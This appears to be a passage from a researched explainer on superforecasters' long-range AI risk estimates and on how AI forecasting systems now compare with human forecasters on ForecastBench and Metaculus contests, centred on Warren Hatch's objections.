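Superforecasters' expectation of slower change was more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, but the experts' forecast was almost twice the superforecasters'.

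Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

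### How far ahead can forecasters see?

Dan Gardner, Tetlock's co-author on *Superforecasting*, writes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) that superforecasters' proven skill extends perhaps a year or two into the future. Hatch gave the same range in 2020. According to a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead in the original tournament were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But Gardner thinks every subject has a horizon beyond which forecasts are no better than a coin flip. He adds that nobody knows how well superforecasters can anticipate rare, high-impact events, because there are too few such events to measure it.

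Old predictions don't fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collects predictions from the 1970s and 1980s on subjects such as satellites, population and cars. But many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, partly because forecasters can't yet precisely describe the technologies and circumstances involved.

A rare exception is a set of forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once 25 years had passed since the later round. Participants had estimated which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast which countries' borders would change. Nuclear status and borders both usually change slowly.

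On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other well-educated participants scored 0.057, on the 0-to-1 version of the scale. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also easily beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the researchers calculated that rate with hindsight. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that was not statistically significant. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

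Some long-range forecasting is therefore possible, and subject knowledge sometimes helps. But only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI is not one of them. None of the participants were superforecasters, since the Good Judgment Project did not yet exist.

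The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists said 11%, and the others said 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse if someone had. Until a disaster happens, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability will have the best scores.

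For this reason they recommend a logarithmic score for extreme risks. If extinction happened, a forecast of 3% would have a Brier score of 0.94 and a forecast of 0.38% would score 0.99, barely worse. The logarithmic penalties would be 3.5 and 5.6. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk, but it can't show in advance which low forecast is right.

### The case for each group

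Superforecasters have a proven habit of starting from base rates. People have feared many technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. Killing everyone is also much harder than causing a disaster. Skeptics in the tournament argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach millions of people in remote places.

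Superforecasters also have less at stake than experts, whose careers and reputations may depend on AI being important or dangerous. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks, and the tournament's experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The superforecasters' median, based on 88 forecasts, should also contain less random error than the experts' median, based on 30.

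One argument for trusting the experts is that skill at forecasting elections does not help anyone choose the right base rate for AI. History is reassuring if AI is like other technologies, but there is no precedent if it is the first thing to rival human intelligence. Experts also know more about how AI systems work, and they were less wrong about how quickly those systems would improve. The speed of progress affects estimates of the risk, as superforecasters more than quadrupled their own estimate of extinction by 2100 when they assumed AGI by 2070.

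Experts don't always exaggerate the dangers they study. When the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Combining forecasts also helps less than it seems to if most forecasters make the same mistake, as the superforecasters did about AI progress.

Whether governments and companies will control AI is a different question from how fast it will improve, and is more like the political questions on which superforecasters built their record. Their low estimates of extinction risk are a good reason to doubt very high ones, but the evidence is too thin to treat 0.38% as a measurement. Their inaccurate forecasts of AI progress are a reason to move somewhat toward the experts' estimates.

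The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### How superforecasters' views have moved

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, it asked again how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale compares AI with past technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average had risen by 0.20 points in nine months, to 8.06. The superforecasters' average had risen about twice as much, roughly halving the gap between the groups.

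Superforecasters and experts now largely agree on AGI dates. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

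Multiplying the superforecasters' 80% by the 50% chance of a date by 2047 implies about a 40% chance of AGI by then. In 2023, Good Judgment's panel gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. The two figures don't show that anyone moved their forecast by 23 years, because the panels are different and the newer definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work.

In the ninth wave, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller-scale AI accidents and attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62%. For catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, which are 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow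 and 10% if it is rapid. It is therefore unclear whether superforecasters have also become more worried about the worst outcomes.

### Hatch's approach to long-range questions

Hatch does not appear to have published a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but he has described how to approach distant questions in general. In his interview with Aviva Investors, he said clusters of nearer-term questions suit subjects such as the energy transition. Forecasters can instead pick one question that seems to indicate where a trend is going. For financial assumptions over three and ten years, the firm asks many people for estimates, has them share and vote on comments, and takes the median after a final update.

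Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* explains the trade-off behind these "question clusters". The questions that matter most to decision-makers are often too broad to forecast rigorously, while questions precise enough to score may be too narrow to matter. A cluster combines related questions about different aspects of the broad question, such as politics, finance and security, and can give early warning of a change.

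A cluster of questions about AI risk could cover government restrictions on new models, serious accidents and failures of human control. Forecasters could score their answers to each within a few years. But a near-term event is useful as a warning only if it is more likely when catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Seeing an event that is twice as likely when catastrophe is coming would raise that chance to about 2%.

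Such signs have been hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators from the participants most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly high agreement. When both groups expect the same events over the next few years, those events can't show which group is right about 2100. The same problem affects the panel's forecast of a major AI accident or attack by 2050. Superforecasters and experts both think it more likely than not, so if it happens, how well people respond may be the most informative evidence.

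## Does Hatch think AI will replace human forecasters?

Hatch does not expect AI to replace human forecasters. He expects machines to do best on questions with plenty of data and stable conditions, and people to remain better where data are scarce and conditions are changing. He has described roughly this division of labor since 2020. Since then, AI has gone from helping forecasters with calculations to making its own competitive forecasts, and the human advantage has become much harder to demonstrate.

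### Humans and machines

On Manifold in 2020, Hatch said that "humans and machines is really the way to go" and described three uses for machines. Individual forecasters use them to collect data and find base rates, as he does with a spreadsheet. An algorithm then combines the forecasts, which he said could add 10 to 20 percentage points to accuracy in the original project. Finally, the combined forecast can go into a larger system alongside other data. He thought machines might eventually take over some decisions entirely, perhaps in radiology, but said they were "not there yet" on more subjective ones.

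He also mentioned research into which combinations of people and machines could beat the wisdom of the crowd, and said that as far as he knew the results were inconclusive. His description fits the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017. Research teams built systems that gave volunteer forecasters help from statistical models and other software. Good Judgment says that 100 superforecasters beat these machine-aided crowds. That is compatible with Hatch's account, because the superforecasters could have won whether or not the software helped the volunteers. The contest predates modern language models, so its results are weak evidence about today's AI.

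In September 2025 Hatch told The Guardian that the answer was "human and AI". He expected AI to excel at some kinds of question, and Gardner quotes him giving monthly inflation rates as an example. In February 2026 Hatch told The New York Times that when data are sparse and conditions are in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition".

That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Language models learn from text about the past, but superforecasters also start from the past when they look for a base rate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that people often rely on judgment only because a full analysis would take too long. AI needs this shortcut less. For example, an AI forecaster built by the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't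 compete with the best people on social and political questions.

Tetlock also seems less sure than Hatch that people will keep a role in forecasting. At a June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he said it was strange to work so hard on human probability judgment when AI might soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans".

### How ForecastBench works

Much of the dispute concerns ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasts. Its dataset questions come from templates filled with regularly published figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. Its market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Manifold (the prediction market, not the podcast). Market questions more often concern one-off events, so the institute considers them in some ways a better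 test of humanlike skill.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems entering now are answering different questions. Some questions are easier than others, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty.

Suppose superforecasters scored 0.12 on questions where a reference forecaster scored 0.20, and an AI system later scored 0.08 on questions where the same reference forecaster scored 0.14. The AI has the lower, and therefore better, raw score, but the superforecasters rank higher because they beat the reference by 0.08 and the AI beat it by only 0.06. This comparison is fair only if the reference forecaster is equally good in both periods. The institute's statistical model is more elaborate than this example, but it also has to connect two periods in which different forecasters answered different questions.

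The leaderboard uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. In October 2026, Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialized AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A score of 68.9 is what a forecaster would get by giving every outcome that happened a 68.9% chance. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, the superforecasters' result is about 0.097, compared with 0.138 for ordinary people.

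### When will AI beat the benchmark?

In a survey the institute published on February 23, 2026, superforecasters expected AI to pass this test sooner than experts and the public did. The median superforecaster said AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark in 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Hatch has not adopted any of these dates as his own.

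The institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that this leaves out their reasons. Many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone wouldn't mean much, because the human forecasts were old and many questions favored whoever could process the most data. One respondent added that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one would eventually reach the milestone by luck. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

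The firm also wrote that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI system on market questions. It reported error scores of 0.40 for the superforecasters and 0.59 for the AI, so the AI's error was 47.5% larger. But measured as a reduction in error, as in the results from the original tournament, the superforecasters' advantage was 32%.

The scores also look wrong. On ForecastBench's 0-to-1 scale, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the reported scores would mean both groups did much worse than guessing. The firm may have misplaced a decimal point. Scores of 0.040 and 0.059 would be plausible, and the percentages would stay the same.

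### The parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards whatever is out of date or irrelevant. Several language models make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability.

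On dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. A system can appear there about 10 days after submission, compared with 50 days for the main leaderboard. The institute's checks suggest that the early rankings are fairly stable. The 17 submissions are not all independent, since one company, Torchcast, submitted the top three.

The institute warned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that results could change as more questions resolve. It also said the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

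The p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system doesn't establish parity with the superforecasters. It means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. That gives little reason to reject equality, but the data could also fit a real difference, just as a coin that lands heads 52 times in 100 could be fair or could have a 60% chance of heads. To show that two forecasters are nearly equal, researchers need to decide how small a difference would be unimportant and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

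Good Judgment's response, *Not So Fast*, adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The institute takes their median, which captures some of the benefit of aggregation but little of the discussion and revision that Hatch considers essential.

The firm also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices. A system that repeats a good market price can score well without any judgment of its own. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported earlier ForecastBench results in which GPT-4.5 was the best model but superforecasters still led.

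At least one AI system does more than copy market prices. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from active prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone, which could not have happened if the system had only repeated the price. The researchers also found that language models' forecasts were too close to 50%, and corrected this by extremizing them (moving them further from 50%), as the Good Judgment Project had done with people's forecasts.

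The firm's best counterexample is a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions. The firm says an AI system did about as well as the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90% before catching up. The Fed cut rates, but the difference in score was small, since a 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01 when the event happens.

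This example also seems to conflict with Hatch's division of labor. Data on interest rates is abundant, and *Not So Fast* itself lists the European Central Bank's rates as a dataset question. If superforecasters still lead on interest rates, the amount of data does not reliably indicate where machines will outperform people.

### Hatch's reply to Scott Alexander

Hatch made his fullest argument in response to the blogger Scott Alexander. In July 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems and the best people were too close to tell which was better. Forced to guess, he gave AI a very slight lead in finance and people a very slight lead in everything else. Hatch replied in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the excitement went beyond "anything anyone has actually measured".

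His main point is that today's AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered the same ForecastBench questions, which the institute confirmed to him. This is a serious limitation, but Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs tests with shared questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results in September.

Metaculus gave 99 questions to 10 of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records and their clear explanations. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. AI bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the 10 bots for the comparison by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 did not affect the selection.

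For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it, so zero is a tie. If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots would score −22. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest season on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | Bots' equivalent forecast if Pros gave 75% |
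|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 67% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 69% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 63% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 74% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 75% |

The Pros' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 season. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, equivalent to the bots giving between 71% and 77% where the Pros gave 75%. This makes a gap like the one in 2025 very unlikely, so it is better evidence of near equality than Cassi's p-value.

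*Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's earlier contests, in which the Pros led "by a large margin". The 2026 results do not support that argument.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Since the teams scored nearly the same, combining forecasts must have helped the bots more, just as it helped the public more than the superforecasters in Karvetski's data. Aggregation is central to Hatch's method, but AI developers can use it too. But adding more bots only helps up to a point, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

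Hatch objects that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. Good Judgment considers forecasters for certification only after they answer at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open, and superforecasters then work in teams. This is a fair distinction, but his post gives no evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than the Pros, as they would now have to be to stay clearly ahead of the best bots. The superforecasters on ForecastBench did not answer the same questions as current AI, and Metaculus, which does have shared questions, has no Good Judgment panel.

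The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, is a looser test. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville calls these "exhibition results". They compare bots with individuals rather than with a working team.

The Economist reported on September 16 that AI beats some of the best human forecasters. By November, Alexander had gone from describing a near tie to saying, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, citing that report and ForecastBench. There is good evidence that AI equals them, at least on short-term questions, but the claim that it beats them depends on the Cup and a few narrow leads.

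Hatch also says that no leaderboard measures the work of writing a good question, and that the hard cases are geopolitics, policy, emerging technology, institutional behavior and strategic risk. He argues that nobody has compared human and AI forecasters on these, so anyone who declares a winner is guessing. By the same reasoning, he can't be confident that people are ahead. The Metaculus questions do cover geopolitics, elections, law and technology, but they resolve within months, and Metaculus, not a decision-maker with a problem to solve, chooses them.

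The evidence for a human advantage is stronger on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that the institute found AI significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted thought it still trailed top superforecasters.

The evidence on emerging technology supports Hatch's view less. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters both underestimate AI progress every year. For example, he says that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) that year.

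### The business and the challenge

Hatch has a commercial stake in this argument, and he ends his reply by reminding AI developers of Good Judgment's trademarks and offering to discuss their commercial use. But the firm already uses AI for tasks from generating questions to writing reports, and Hatch says it is building its own AI tools for forecasting and writing questions. If those tools work, humans may not keep their advantage in writing questions either.

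Good Judgment says it always keeps people involved in client work and has not found language models equal to superforecasters, though it admits the sample is small.

AI could take much of this business without being more accurate. Alexander paid $8 for one system to estimate the chance that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. It took five minutes and gave 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. Alexander estimates that hiring a human team would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. A client with hundreds of questions might accept slightly worse forecasts at the AI system's price.

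Hatch wants a contest in which people and AI get the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules, with enough questions to give a meaningful result. Good Judgment would also allow regular updates, include different time horizons and take topics from real decision-makers. Hatch has invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, and described the response as "crickets". No lab appears to have publicly accepted since, although xAI and Google DeepMind already enter ForecastBench.

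The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. If current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the round will address Hatch's main objection. *Not So Fast* argues that another one-time set of forecasts would also soon go out of date. To test the method Hatch sells, the institute would need to let superforecasters discuss the questions and revise their forecasts until the answers are known, and give the AI systems the same chance to update.
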